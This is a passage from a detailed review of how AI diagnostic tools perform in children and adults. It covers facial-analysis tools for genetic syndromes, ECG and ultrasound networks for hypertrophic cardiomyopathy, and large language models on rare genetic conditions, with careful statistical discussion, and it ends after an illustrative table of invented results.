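| Age | Photographs | Right syndrome first | In first 5 | In first 10 | In first 30 |
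|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 53 | 52.8% | 71.7% | 79.2% | 90.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 137 | 56.2% | 75.9% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 115 | 57.4% | 83.5% | 86.1% | 90.4% |
| 10 and over | 165 | 58.2% | 71.5% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| Unknown | 412 | 56.3% | 76.5% | 84.7% | 92.2% |

The tool did worst in infants, as Lesmann and colleagues write, only when judged by its first suggestion. That suggestion was right for 52.8% of the 53 infant photographs, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 66%, which easily covers the other groups' results. On the three longer lists, the tool did worst in people aged 10 and over, although its first suggestion was right slightly more often for them than for any other group. It left the right syndrome out of its 30 suggestions for 24 of the 165 photographs in this group (14.5%), compared with 29 of the 305 photographs of younger children (9.5%). Chance could produce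 a gap this size (p ≈ 0.1).

These figures provide little information about adults because the oldest group includes both 10-year-olds and 60-year-olds, and nearly half of the test photographs have no recorded age.

The age groups may also contain different disorders, some easier to recognise than others. The same study's comparison of patients by ancestry shows how much this can matter. Across all disorders, the tool put the right syndrome first for 62% of the photographs of African patients and 55% of those of European patients. The European photographs covered many more disorders, including very rare ones. When Lesmann and colleagues kept only the six disorders that both groups had, the order reversed, with 64% for African patients and 81% for European patients, though these figures come from only 14 and 32 photographs respectively. They did not repeat this analysis for age, so the mix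 of disorders could be hiding a real gap between ages in the table or creating an apparent one.

### A screening tool for children

*Machine learning tool detects the risk of genetic syndromes in children*, from Children's National Hospital in the US, describes a competitor to D-Score designed to allow for normal differences in facial appearance related to age, sex and ethnic background. Researchers at the hospital trained the tool on photographs of 2,800 children from 28 countries. Like D-Score, it estimates whether a child is likely to have a syndrome but does not identify which one. Its average accuracy was 88%.

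The hospital gives no separate figures for different ages, so this average could hide a gap between infants and older children. It also does not show how the tool would perform in adults, whom it was not built for.

Reiter and colleagues note that in the study behind the tool, Porras, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2021) reported an AUC of 0.94 on a private set of photographs. The tool was not publicly available, so Reiter's group could not test it alongside D-Score.

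### The same patients at different ages

The Berlin and Bonn studies compared age groups made up of different people. Following the same people over time avoids the problem that the mix of disorders can differ between age groups. Latorre-Pellicer, Ascaso and colleagues (2020) did this on a small scale in *Evaluating Face2Gene as a Tool to Identify Cornelia de Lange Syndrome*. Cornelia de Lange syndrome causes intellectual disability, slow growth, limb abnormalities and a recognisable face, often with thick eyebrows that meet in the middle, a short nose and a thin upper lip. Some doctors had suggested that the syndrome becomes harder to diagnose with age because the features coarsen.

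The group first ran DeepGestalt on one photograph each of 49 patients aged 1 to 41, all with a confirmed genetic cause. The tool ranked the correct syndrome first for 41 patients and in its top five for 47, and the group saw no difference between the youngest and oldest patients. But half of the patients were 5 or younger, so there cannot have been many adults.

The group then collected 49 photographs of 15 patients at different ages, from 1 to 33. DeepGestalt's first suggestion for each patient was the same in every photograph. The rest of the top five varied considerably from one age to another, although the second suggestion was somewhat more stable.

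For two of the 15 patients, the first suggestion was the same wrong syndrome at every age (KBG syndrome for one and CHARGE syndrome for the other). A doctor who tried again with a newer photograph would have got the same wrong answer, and might have taken the agreement as confirmation. The changes further down the list also matter, because doctors often use the whole list to decide which genes to test.

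Fifteen patients are too few to rule out an effect of age. Even if none of them changes, the share of all such patients who would change could still be as high as 22%. The result may also depend on the syndrome. Latorre-Pellicer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which age affected Face2Gene's results in Down syndrome and in inherited metabolic disorders.

Crisponi syndrome, which Pascolini and colleagues studied, is another possible exception. Affected infants have trouble feeding and regulating their temperature, and their facial muscles contract when they cry or someone touches them. The severe signs usually ease after the age of two. DeepGestalt was best at recognising the 30 patients photographed during a contraction. Among the others, it recognised the 19 aged 0 to 5 more readily than the 13 aged 6 to 15, and it never put the syndrome first in the older group. Pascolini and colleagues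 think the facial features may soften over time, but also that medical tubes in some photographs may have interfered with the analysis. They left out adults because they found too few pictures.

### Combining photographs from different ages

Newer versions of GestaltMatcher can use several photographs of one patient. In *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval*, Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues (2026) used a larger release of the database, containing 15,381 photographs of 11,548 patients with 710 disorders. They changed how GestaltMatcher compares faces but kept the same network.

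The first change was to average the coordinates of all of a patient's photographs before looking for a match. Among 156 patients who had two or more photographs and a disorder in the network's training data, this raised the share whose correct disorder ranked first from 46% to 56%. For disorders not in the training data, the share stayed at about 19%.

The gain suggests that, across many disorders, photographs of the same person are less interchangeable than they seemed in Cornelia de Lange syndrome. Age is one possible reason, but pose, expression and lighting also vary between photographs. Hustinx and colleagues found no strong link between the age range of a patient's photographs and how much the patient benefited, but they warn that they probably had too few patients to detect one.

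The second change was to represent each disorder by an average face as well as by individual patients. The new distance from a patient to a disorder is

D = 0.75 × (distance to the disorder's average) + 0.25 × (distance to its closest photograph).

With both changes, the share of patients with the right disorder in first place rose from 39% to 49% for disorders seen in training, and from 19% to 24% for the rest. (These figures cover all the test patients, including those with a single photograph.)

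However, using an average face could put adults at a disadvantage. If a disorder changes the face with age and most of its photographs show young children, the average will resemble a young child, and three-quarters of an adult's distance from the disorder will depend on that average. The remaining quarter still lets an adult match another adult in the gallery, if there is one. Hustinx and colleagues acknowledge that a single average may not suit disorders with age-dependent features, and propose using several averages per disorder once the database is large enough. They did not report accuracy by age, so the new method's effect on accuracy for adults is unknown.

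## Detecting hypertrophic cardiomyopathy from heart tests in children and adults

Facial analysis tools were trained mostly on children, but the main neural networks for detecting hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), a thickening of the heart muscle, were trained on adults. It is still unclear how well they work in small children and very old people.

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy can cause dangerous heart rhythms and sudden death, but many people have it for years without symptoms. It is often inherited. In *Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy detection with artificial intelligence electrocardiography in international cohorts* (Siontis, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2024), 194 (48%) of the 405 adult patients with genetic results carried a variant known or likely to cause the disease.

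Doctors diagnose HCM in an adult when the wall of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, is at least 15 mm thick and nothing else explains it. For someone with an affected relative or a known variant, 13 mm is enough. The reference standard is therefore heart imaging rather than a DNA test, so a child who carries a faulty gene but still has a normal heart counts as unaffected.

### How a network reads an electrocardiogram

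An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltages that reach the skin as an electrical wave crosses the heart. The standard test has 12 leads, each showing the wave from a different angle. Every heartbeat produces a sharp spike as the ventricles contract and a lower, rounder T wave as they recover. Thick muscle tends to make the spikes taller and can turn the T wave upside down. High blood pressure can cause the same changes, and Siontis and colleagues note that 5% to 10% of people with HCM have a normal ECG.

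The most thoroughly tested network comes from the Mayo Clinic in the US. Its input is a ten-second ECG with 500 readings per second from each lead, which makes a grid of 12 × 5,000 numbers. It is a convolutional network, a type that Kim, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, describe as using local filters to pick out shapes. A filter is a short list of weights w₁ to wₘ that slides along the signal x. At each position t it computes

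y(t) = w₁x(t) + w₂x(t+1) + … + wₘx(t+m−1),

which is large where the signal resembles the filter. Some filters work within a lead and others combine leads. Later layers build larger patterns from the results, and the last one gives a probability of HCM. During training, the software adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the known diagnoses. The network does not receive the patient's age, so it cannot apply one standard to a toddler and another to a pensioner unless it can infer the age from the signal.

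### From adults to children

The Mayo researchers developed the network on 2,448 patients with HCM and 51,153 controls of similar age and sex, then tested it on another 612 patients and 12,788 controls. The patients' average age was about 55. The AUC was 0.96, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. Mayo Clinic reported that the network did best in people under 40. In younger patients its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity 92%.

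*Detection of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy by an artificial intelligence electrocardiogram in children* (2021) then applied the adult network to 300 patients aged 18 or younger (average age 12.5) and 18,439 controls. The AUC was 0.98, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 95%, so the network did at least as well in children as in the adults it was trained on.

*Early Diagnosis of Cardiovascular Diseases in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Almansouri, Awe and colleagues, 2024) reports that an AI model detected hypertrophic cardiomyopathy less well in children under 5 (AUC 0.93) than in those aged 15 to 18 (AUC 0.99).

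The 300 patients had an average age of 12.5, so few of them can have been under 5. If 20 were, the 95% interval for their AUC would be roughly 0.85 to 1, which includes the older group's result. A difference in this direction between the age groups is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The children were also patients of the hospital where the network was developed. When Siontis and colleagues tested the same network on adults in Bern, Oxford and Seoul, its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and its sensitivity ranged from 62% in Bern to 93% in Seoul. A similar drop could occur in children at other hospitals.

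### Why a PPV of 22% does not carry over to screening

The children's study reported a PPV of 22%, but this figure depends on how many controls the researchers collected. In the study, 1 in 62 children had the disease (300 of 18,739). Siontis and colleagues give an estimate of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 for the general population.

The correction needs only the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence p:

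PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

At a prevalence of 1 in 500, this gives

(0.92 × 0.002) / (0.92 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) = 0.036.

The same network, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 95%, would do the following among 100,000 people:

| Prevalence | Affected | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 62 (as in the study) | 1,601 | 1,473 | 4,920 | 23% |
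| 1 in 200 | 500 | 460 | 4,975 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 500 | 200 | 184 | 4,990 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 18 | 4,999 | 0.4% |

(The top row differs slightly from the reported 22% because the sensitivity and specificity are rounded.)

The number of real cases flagged changes from row to row, but the number of false alarms hardly does. If 1 in 500 people have HCM, 27 of every 28 people flagged would not have it but would need a heart scan to find that out.

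The prevalence in the last row is invented, but it is relevant to children. The heart muscle often thickens only in adolescence or later, so HCM must be rarer in five-year-olds than in the whole population. The PPV would therefore be lower in young children even if the network ranked them as accurately as it ranks teenagers.

A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives. The Mayo group set its threshold at a probability of 11%, which maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity in adults. This method weights the two equally, whatever the prevalence. Siontis and colleagues recommend a higher threshold for screening, when nearly everyone is healthy. To reach a PPV of 22% at a prevalence of 1 in 500 without losing any sensitivity, the network would need a specificity of about 99.3%. In practice, raising the threshold also causes the network to miss more patients.

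### False alarms in older adults

The study in Bern, Oxford and Seoul is the best evidence on how the Mayo network's accuracy varies across adulthood. It included 773 adults with HCM and 3,867 controls who had had an ECG in ordinary hospital care, and it kept the threshold of 11%:

| Age | With HCM | Controls | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 105 | 301 | 0.94 | 80% | 94% |
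| 40 to 59 | 366 | 1,059 | 0.93 | 84% | 92% |
| 60 to 79 | 292 | 1,842 | 0.92 | 83% | 87% |
| 80 and over | 10 | 665 | 0.76 | 50% | 81% |

The AUC and sensitivity barely change up to age 79, but the share of controls wrongly flagged rises from 6% under 40 to 13% at ages 60 to 79, and to 19% from age 80. Each group has hundreds of controls, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. Someone who looked only at the AUC would miss the doubling of false alarms before age 80. D-Score may have the same problem with older faces, but in this case the error rates are published.

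Differences between hospitals don't easily explain the rise either, since Bern supplied 74% of the controls under 40 and 99% of those aged 80 and over. Specificity rose from 87.7% to 90.4% when Siontis and colleagues kept only controls who matched the patients in age and sex, which made the control group younger.

The poor sensitivity in the oldest group is much less certain. The network detected the disease in five of ten patients, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%. Seven of the ten came from Bern, where the network missed more than a third of patients across all ages. The poor sensitivity could therefore be due to the hospital, its ECG machines or its patients' other illnesses, with little effect from age.

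The paper's AUC intervals are 0.91 to 0.97 for people under 40 and 0.62 to 0.91 for those over 80. A rough comparison of these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.02. The paper reports a single p-value of 0.60 for differences in AUC by age, which is hard to reconcile with those intervals and would better fit a comparison of two of the younger groups. With ten patients, neither p-value is very reliable.

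### An ultrasound tool that did better under 60

An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, directly shows how thick the muscle is. Karra, Klempfner and colleagues (2026), in *Point-of-care echocardiography screening for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy using automated deep-learning analysis*, built a tool that uses two standard views. One network estimates the probability of HCM from the heart's shape and motion, and another measures the thickness of its walls. The measured thickness raises or lowers this probability only in borderline cases.

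The group tested the tool on 12,096 adults at an Israeli hospital, of whom 119 had HCM. Overall, the AUC was 0.982, the sensitivity 88.2% and the specificity 97.3%. In people under 60, the AUC was 0.999 and the specificity 99.1%, compared with 0.976 and 96.8% in older people. The false positive rate was therefore about three and a half times as high in the older group (3.2% versus 0.9%), even though the input was an ultrasound scan rather than an ECG.

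The sensitivity figures are less clear because the paper's text gives 96.8% for people under 60 and 88.1% for older people, while its table gives 96.2% and 85.9%. The paper lists 32 younger and 87 older patients with HCM, but the table's percentages and confidence intervals fit the tool detecting 25 of 26 younger patients and 79 of 92 older ones. On any of these counts, the tool missed one younger patient and about 13 older ones. If the listed group sizes are right, a gap like this would arise by chance about one time in ten.

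The PPV was 25%, close to the 22% in the children's ECG study, but about 1% of these patients had HCM. They had all come for a heart scan, so the tool's PPV in the general population would be lower.

### Commercial ECG tools

Viz HCM, from the US company Viz.ai, is designed to raise few false alarms. According to the company's summary of *Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy on Electrocardiogram using Artificial Intelligence* (Hillis and Ho, 2024), the tool had a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1% in 293 patients and 2,912 controls. At a prevalence of 1 in 500, those rates imply a PPV of about 13%, several times that of the Mayo network at its usual threshold. The tradeoff is that the tool misses almost a third of patients.

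Researchers at two independent hospitals have compared the algorithm's accuracy across age groups. In *Advanced Diagnosis of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy with AI-ECG*, Lewontin, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) tested it on 230 patients and 174 controls. The AUC was 0.91 in people aged 60 or under and 0.89 in older people, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.95).

In *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram*, Park, Kermanshahchi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool on 150 patients and 83 controls, using heart MRI as the reference standard. Three of the researchers work for Viz.ai. The tool detected 87 of the patients, a sensitivity of 58%. The median age was 60 among the patients it detected and 66 among those it missed. After adjustment for sex, race, wall thickness and the location of the thickening, the odds of detection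 fell by 1.3% per year of age, which was not statistically significant. Over 20 years, that is a 23% fall, with a 95% interval from a 55% fall to a 27% rise, so the study does not rule out a large disadvantage for older patients.

There were no false positives among the 83 controls, so the reported PPV was 100%. But the lower bound of the confidence interval for specificity was 95.6%, and with that specificity the PPV would be 2.6% in a population where 1 in 500 people have the disease. The controls were also unusually easy to classify. Their median age was 49, and Park and colleagues had chosen nearly all of them because MRI showed no sign of heart muscle disease. The test didn't include older people whose hearts had thickened from high blood pressure, who are likely to cause false positives in practice.

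Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* describes a more realistic trial, in which researchers ran an algorithm on patients' ECGs as they came in. About 5% of the ECGs it flagged belonged to people with undiagnosed HCM. The lead investigator said the algorithm did well in patients of different ages.

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised Viz HCM under the number DEN230003. Park and colleagues ran it only on people aged 18 and over without pacemakers. We can't tell from a study's age limit which ages a regulator has cleared, or from the Mayo network's success in teenagers how well another company's network would work in that age group.

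### Why small children may be harder

A young child's normal ECG differs from an adult's. At birth the right side of the heart is relatively thick because it has worked hard in the womb, and T waves that would look abnormal in a 50-year-old are common in healthy children. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiology*, a 2026 review, lists these normal changes with age as one reason doctors find children's ECGs hard to read. The changes may especially affect the Mayo network, because its developers found that the recovery phase of the heartbeat, which includes the T wave, mattered most to its output.

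*Artificial Intelligence in Sports Medicine*, a review of ECG analysis in athletes, attributes the network's weaker results in small children to complex features of their ECGs that AI does not take into account. This is plausible, but the review does not test it. To support this explanation, a study would need to show that the extra errors occur in children whose ECGs look least like an adult's.

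A network for other heart problems offers some indirect support. In *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used more than a million ECGs to recognise 116 types of abnormality. Of these, 43 are rare, but they are mostly electrical faults and unusual heart attacks, so this is not a test for genetic disease. The network first learned to fill in hidden stretches of an ECG and to predict the patient's age and sex from the signal, which the group hoped would make it equally accurate for everyone.

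Between the ages of 10 and 90, the network's AUC and specificity were above 90%. Under 10, the AUC was 88% and the specificity 78%. Over 90, the specificity was 85%. The low specificity in children is consistent with the network misclassifying normal features of a child's ECG as disease. Training the network to recognise a patient's age evidently did not remove these gaps, although Huang and colleagues did not show how large they would have been without that training.

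Another possible reason is that the disease has not fully developed. This could only apply to children who have been diagnosed but whose heart muscle is only mildly thickened. These studies don't count children whose heart muscle is still normal as patients, so those children cannot lower the measured sensitivity. However, children diagnosed before the age of 12 have hearts much like those of children diagnosed later.

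Milder disease is harder to detect, at least in adults. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (Babur Guler, Guler and colleagues, 2026) tested a research tool from Yale University on 681 patients with confirmed HCM. The median probability of HCM it gave them was only 38.8%. It gave higher probabilities to patients with thicker heart walls, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.30), and a median of 2% to the 11 patients with a normal ECG. The patients' average age was 53, so applying these results to children is an extrapolation.

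Children with HCM sometimes have normal ECGs. *Patterns of electrocardiographic abnormalities in children* examined 482 ECGs from patients with HCM aged from one day to 21 years. Of these, 12% were normal, about the same share as among the adults in Bern, Oxford and Seoul (11%). Another 24% showed signs of thickening in both ventricles, a pattern that may be rare in training data from adults.

AUC does not measure whether a child from an affected family will develop hypertrophic cardiomyopathy later. A negative result at age six can be correct even if the child has the disease by 16.

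### Why older people set off more false alarms

Other conditions that thicken the heart are more common in older people. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, a 2026 review, lists high blood pressure, a narrowed aortic valve and amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart muscle. It also lists athletic training, which is more of a problem in the young.

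Karra and colleagues came closest to testing this explanation. Among their patients without HCM, those whose wall between the ventricles was at least 15 mm thick had higher rates of high blood pressure (58%), a narrowed aortic valve (18%) and amyloidosis (4%) than the rest. Among patients with walls this thick, the tool's specificity was 72.5%, compared with 97.3% overall, so it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of those whose hearts were thick for some other reason.

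The Mayo network similarly flagged 27% of controls with inverted T waves, compared with 12% of the others. It flagged 19% of controls whose ECG showed signs of thick muscle, again compared with 12% of the rest. These comparisons show that look-alike conditions cause false alarms. Neither research group split the comparisons by age, so they don't establish how much of the rise in false alarms with age these conditions explain.

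The evidence suggests that high blood pressure does not hide HCM in people who have both. The Mayo network's median predicted probability of HCM was 83% for patients with HCM and high blood pressure and 86% for patients with HCM alone, a difference that chance could easily produce.

False alarms of this kind can still point to other heart disease. Karra and colleagues also applied their tool to handheld scans of 1,047 hospital patients with a median age of 73, made by junior doctors with little training. It flagged 65 patients, 49 of whom had a full scan on record. Of those 49, eight had HCM, another three had amyloidosis, which is also a serious disease, and nine more had signs that strongly suggested some disease of the heart muscle.

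## Large language models on genetic conditions in children and adults

A doctor or patient can ask a large language model about any genetic disorder at any age, whereas tools that analyze faces or hearts each read one kind of measurement. Othman and colleagues found no clear difference between how well such models described affected children and affected adults, although they had expected better descriptions of children because most published cases are children. But they tested two models that are now long out of date, and they asked the models to describe patients with a named disorder, not to diagnose patients.

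### Five age patterns

The group started with 793 conditions from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, and kept 282 that have a clear genetic cause. It left out conditions with low or unclear penetrance, which probably removed some of the disorders in which age matters most. It then sorted the rest into five categories:

| Category | Conditions | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to childhood | 33 | Most patients die before adulthood, or the signs fade by then | Rhizomelic chondrodysplasia punctata |
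| Limited to adulthood | 13 | Signs appear after 18, or occasionally in adolescence | GNE myopathy |
| Management change | 53 | Treatment changes with age, whether or not the signs do | Homocystinuria |
| Presentation change | 33 | Signs change with age, but treatment does not | Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome |
| No change | 150 | Neither signs nor treatment change | Treacher Collins syndrome |

A condition whose signs and treatment both change with age is classified as a management change. Pompe disease is one example. Primary carnitine deficiency is classified as a presentation change because doctors treat it with carnitine at every age. Since some conditions in the management category also have signs that change, the signs change with age in more than 33 of the conditions. The management category also includes conditions that look the same throughout life but have a drug approved only for adults.

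### Grading invented patients

The group asked each model to write vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients, for a child and an adult with each condition. GPT-3.5, from OpenAI, received only the name of the condition. Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, wrote one pair of vignettes from the name alone and another with descriptions from Orphanet and GeneReviews added to the prompt. Together, the models wrote 1,692 vignettes.

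Three clinicians each graded about a third of the conditions. A vignette earned one point if its facts were correct and another if it included the essential features. For example, a description of Friedreich ataxia that left out poor coordination and slurred speech would be incomplete.

Neither model's scores differed significantly between children and adults in the three categories that span childhood and adulthood. GPT-3.5 and the version of Llama-2 with added descriptions were factually correct in 68% to 85% of vignettes and complete in 73% to 94%. Excluding 23 conditions that were hard to categorise because they might have several forms gave a similar result.

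For conditions limited to one part of life, the models did worse when the prompt asked for a patient of the wrong age. One vignette described a 10-year-old with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerves that control movement, which typically affects adults. Another described a 35-year-old with rhizomelic chondrodysplasia punctata, which few patients survive past the age of 10. The prompts invited these mistakes, but a student who asked the same question could get a fluent description of a patient who hardly ever exists. GPT-3.5 did once refuse to describe a child with ALS. (The paper counts a second refusal, for an adult with infantile myofibromatosis, but the quoted output only warns that such cases are rare and then begins the vignette.)

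The ages in the vignettes suggest that the models had learned something about when disorders appear. The invented children had an average age of 1.4 to 3.2 years for childhood-only conditions and 7.7 to 11.2 years for adult-only ones. For 11 metabolic diseases that cause a crisis soon after birth, the patients GPT-3.5 invented had an average age of 1.2 years, compared with 3.9 years across all 74 metabolic conditions. The lower average is appropriate for these diseases, but it still means that some vignettes described children well past the newborn period.

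The average age across all the child vignettes was 5, so the study mostly compares young children with adults and provides little information about teenagers or elderly people.

### Dialogues and management plans

Llama-2 also generated both sides of a conversation between a geneticist and a patient or parent, with up to three turns each. Only the patient's side had access to the vignette. One clinician scored the dialogues out of 15, and the average was about 13 for both children and adults.

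This comparison was unlikely to reveal an age gap, because the group used only conditions for which Llama-2 had already written accurate vignettes. That left 41 of the 86 conditions in the management and presentation categories. If the model described a condition well in children but badly in adults, the condition had already dropped out. (The paper's overall averages also appear to have the child and adult columns the wrong way round, because they match its averages by category only when swapped.)

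Llama-2 did much worse at writing management plans for the 53 conditions whose treatment changes with age. The prompt gave it the diagnosis and the patient's age and sex. Its plans were correct for 55% of the children and 58% of the adults, and complete for 66% of the children and 65% of the adults. Only 34% of the plans for children and 26% of those for adults were both correct and complete.

Othman and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on only the ten conditions on which Llama-2 had scored worst. For each age group, nine of the ten plans were correct, but eight were complete for children and only five for adults. Seven of the plans for children and four of those for adults were both correct and complete (p = 0.08). The group had originally expected better results for children, but ten conditions are too few to establish a difference.

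### Why the study could have missed a gap

Llama-2's management plans did better for children than for adults by 8 points. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.32), but the true difference may still be large. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from an 8-point advantage for adults to a 23-point advantage for children.

The group made many comparisons using the vignettes, so it lowered the p-value required for significance from 0.05 to 0.005. This reduces the risk of false positives but increases the risk of missing a real difference.

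Suppose that a model describes a condition accurately only in children 30% of the time, and only in adults 10% of the time. It does equally well or badly at both ages in the other 60%. The true gap is then 20 points. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores for a condition is

√(0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2²) = 0.6,

so with n conditions the standard error is 0.6/√n. At the stricter threshold, the chance of detecting this gap would be about 14% with the 33 presentation-change conditions, 31% with the 53 management-change conditions, and 89% with the 150 conditions that do not change. The study was therefore much better at detecting a gap where there was least reason to expect one.

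The paper's threshold for significance was strict. GPT-3.5 described adults more accurately than children for the 13 adult-only conditions, as expected, but even this difference was not significant, with a p-value of 0.0124.

Researchers can show that two results are effectively equal by setting in advance the largest difference they would accept, then testing whether the true difference is smaller. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) did this in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* when they compared questions in English and Turkish. Othman and colleagues did not, so their results are compatible with equal performance but do not establish it.

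### Describing a disorder and diagnosing it

Even a model that wrote equally good vignettes for every age could be worse at diagnosing adults. Let D be a disorder, F the patient's findings and a the patient's age. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the disorder is

P(D | F, a) = P(F | D, a) × P(D | a) / P(F | a).

To write a vignette, a model must estimate, at least roughly, how likely findings F are in a person of age a with disorder D, P(F | D, a). Diagnosis also depends on how common the disorder is at that age, P(D | a), and how often people of that age have the same findings for any reason, P(F | a).

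Take primary carnitine deficiency, which makes some adults tire easily. As an invented example, suppose that it affects one adult in 50,000, that half of these adults tire easily, and that 10% of all adults do. The chance that an adult who tires easily has the disorder is then

0.5 × (1/50,000) / 0.1 = 1 in 10,000.

A vignette of a tired adult could be rated fully accurate, but no doctor or model could diagnose the deficiency from it. The signs in an affected toddler are much stronger clues. Vignettes of adults and children can therefore score equally well even if diagnostic accuracy differs greatly between the two groups.

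The grading may also have been too lenient for the adult vignettes. The clinicians judged completeness partly by published descriptions of each disorder, including those in Orphanet and GeneReviews. If these sources contain little about adults, a vignette that gives an adult signs typical of children could still look complete. The version of Llama-2 with added descriptions had a further advantage, because those descriptions came from the same sources.

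### Diagnostic accuracy in newer models

Models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues found that five models available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 97.7% of multiple-choice genetics questions correctly. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5 scored 68.2% on a different set of questions. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 of 40 cases correctly. The low scores for management plans are therefore weak evidence of what a patient would get from a chatbot today.

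There is still very little evidence on whether the newer models diagnose children and adults equally well. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies with 39,529 cases. On average, the models ranked the correct disease first in 43.3% of cases. The paper analysed the results by type of system, type of input and set of test cases, but not by age. In seven of the 15 studies, the model received only a list of standard terms for the patient's signs, so the input often gave no indication of the patient's age.

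RareArena is one of the largest sets of test cases, with nearly 50,000 drawn from published case reports. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it to train and test a model called RaDaR in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. When the case descriptions stopped before any decisive test, RaDaR's five suggestions included the right disease 42.5% of the time. The paper reports results by prevalence, medical specialty and whether the disease is genetic, but gives no separate results for children.

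Chen and colleagues also tested RaDaR on patient records from four hospitals. It was right in 48% of cases at a women's and children's hospital in Singapore, compared with 67%, 73% and 84% at three hospitals in China. The lower accuracy in Singapore may not mean that the model does worse with children. The Singapore records were from 2015 to 2020 and the others from 2024 and 2025, and the hospitals may have treated quite different diseases, which can change accuracy as much as age does.

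The same paper includes a randomised trial in which 76 doctors diagnosed cases from their own specialty. They were right 28% of the time with internet search alone and 49% of the time when they also had RaDaR. The benefit did not differ significantly between paediatrics and internal medicine (p = 0.83). This is weak evidence that RaDaR helps equally with children and adults, because each specialty had only five cases and a fraction of the 76 doctors, so the trial could easily have missed a difference.

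Studies of other recent systems also leave unclear how accuracy varies with age. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, an agent that uses a language model to search databases and check its own suggestions. Given only the patients' signs, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 33.3% of 162 cases from a children's hospital in Hunan and 39.9% of 168 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. Chance could explain the difference, and Xinhua also treats children. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that ranked the right disease first in 71.9% of 283 records from external hospitals, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5. That paper mainly compares results by disease category and type of record.

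Patients whom doctors have failed to diagnose are a harder test. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) gave two models the clinical summaries of 90 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who had eventually received a diagnosis. GPT-4o included the exact diagnosis in its suggestions for 13.3% of the patients, and Llama 3.1 8B for 10.0%. The network's doctors had reached it through clinical review for 5.6%.

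These patients first had symptoms at a median age of 7.6 months, so the result mainly concerns disorders that begin in early childhood. However, the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis was 7.6 years, so many of the patients were no longer infants when doctors wrote the summaries. The study gives no results by age, and they would have been of little use because GPT-4o was right about only 12 patients.

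Newer models do better on such patients. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), a system built on GPT-5.4 put the right diagnosis first for 35 of 72 patients referred to the same network (48.6%). But some of the referral letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In a group of 26 patients whose letters did not, the system diagnosed six correctly (23.1%).

Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a comparison of four models with 78 clinicians on 50 real cases from a hospital in Barcelona, half of them involving rare diseases. The best model, o1-preview, gave the right diagnosis first in 60% of cases, compared with 48.2% for the clinicians. All the patients were children, so the comparison shows that models can be useful in paediatrics, but not whether they are more or less accurate with adults.

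Researchers could fill part of this gap without new patients by rerunning one of Chen and colleagues' tests of RaDaR and splitting the results by age. The test used a public collection of 5,213 solved cases, which records basic demographic details and when each patient's disease began, but Chen and colleagues used only the patients' signs.

### Changing only the stated age

Splitting the results by age would show whether accuracy differs between children and adults, but not why. A model might do worse with adults because their signs are less familiar or less distinctive, or because it gives less weight to genetic disorders when the case description gives the patient's age as 40. A more targeted test can separate these explanations.

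Researchers would first write two cases of the same disorder, one with findings typical of a four-year-old and one with findings typical of a 40-year-old. They would then make a copy of each case and change only the stated age. The table shows invented results for two models:

| Findings | Stated age | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of a child | 4 | 90% | 90% |
| Typical of a child | 40 | 60% | 88% |
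| Typical of an adult | 4 | 80% | 52% |
| Typical of an adult | 40 | 50% | 50% |

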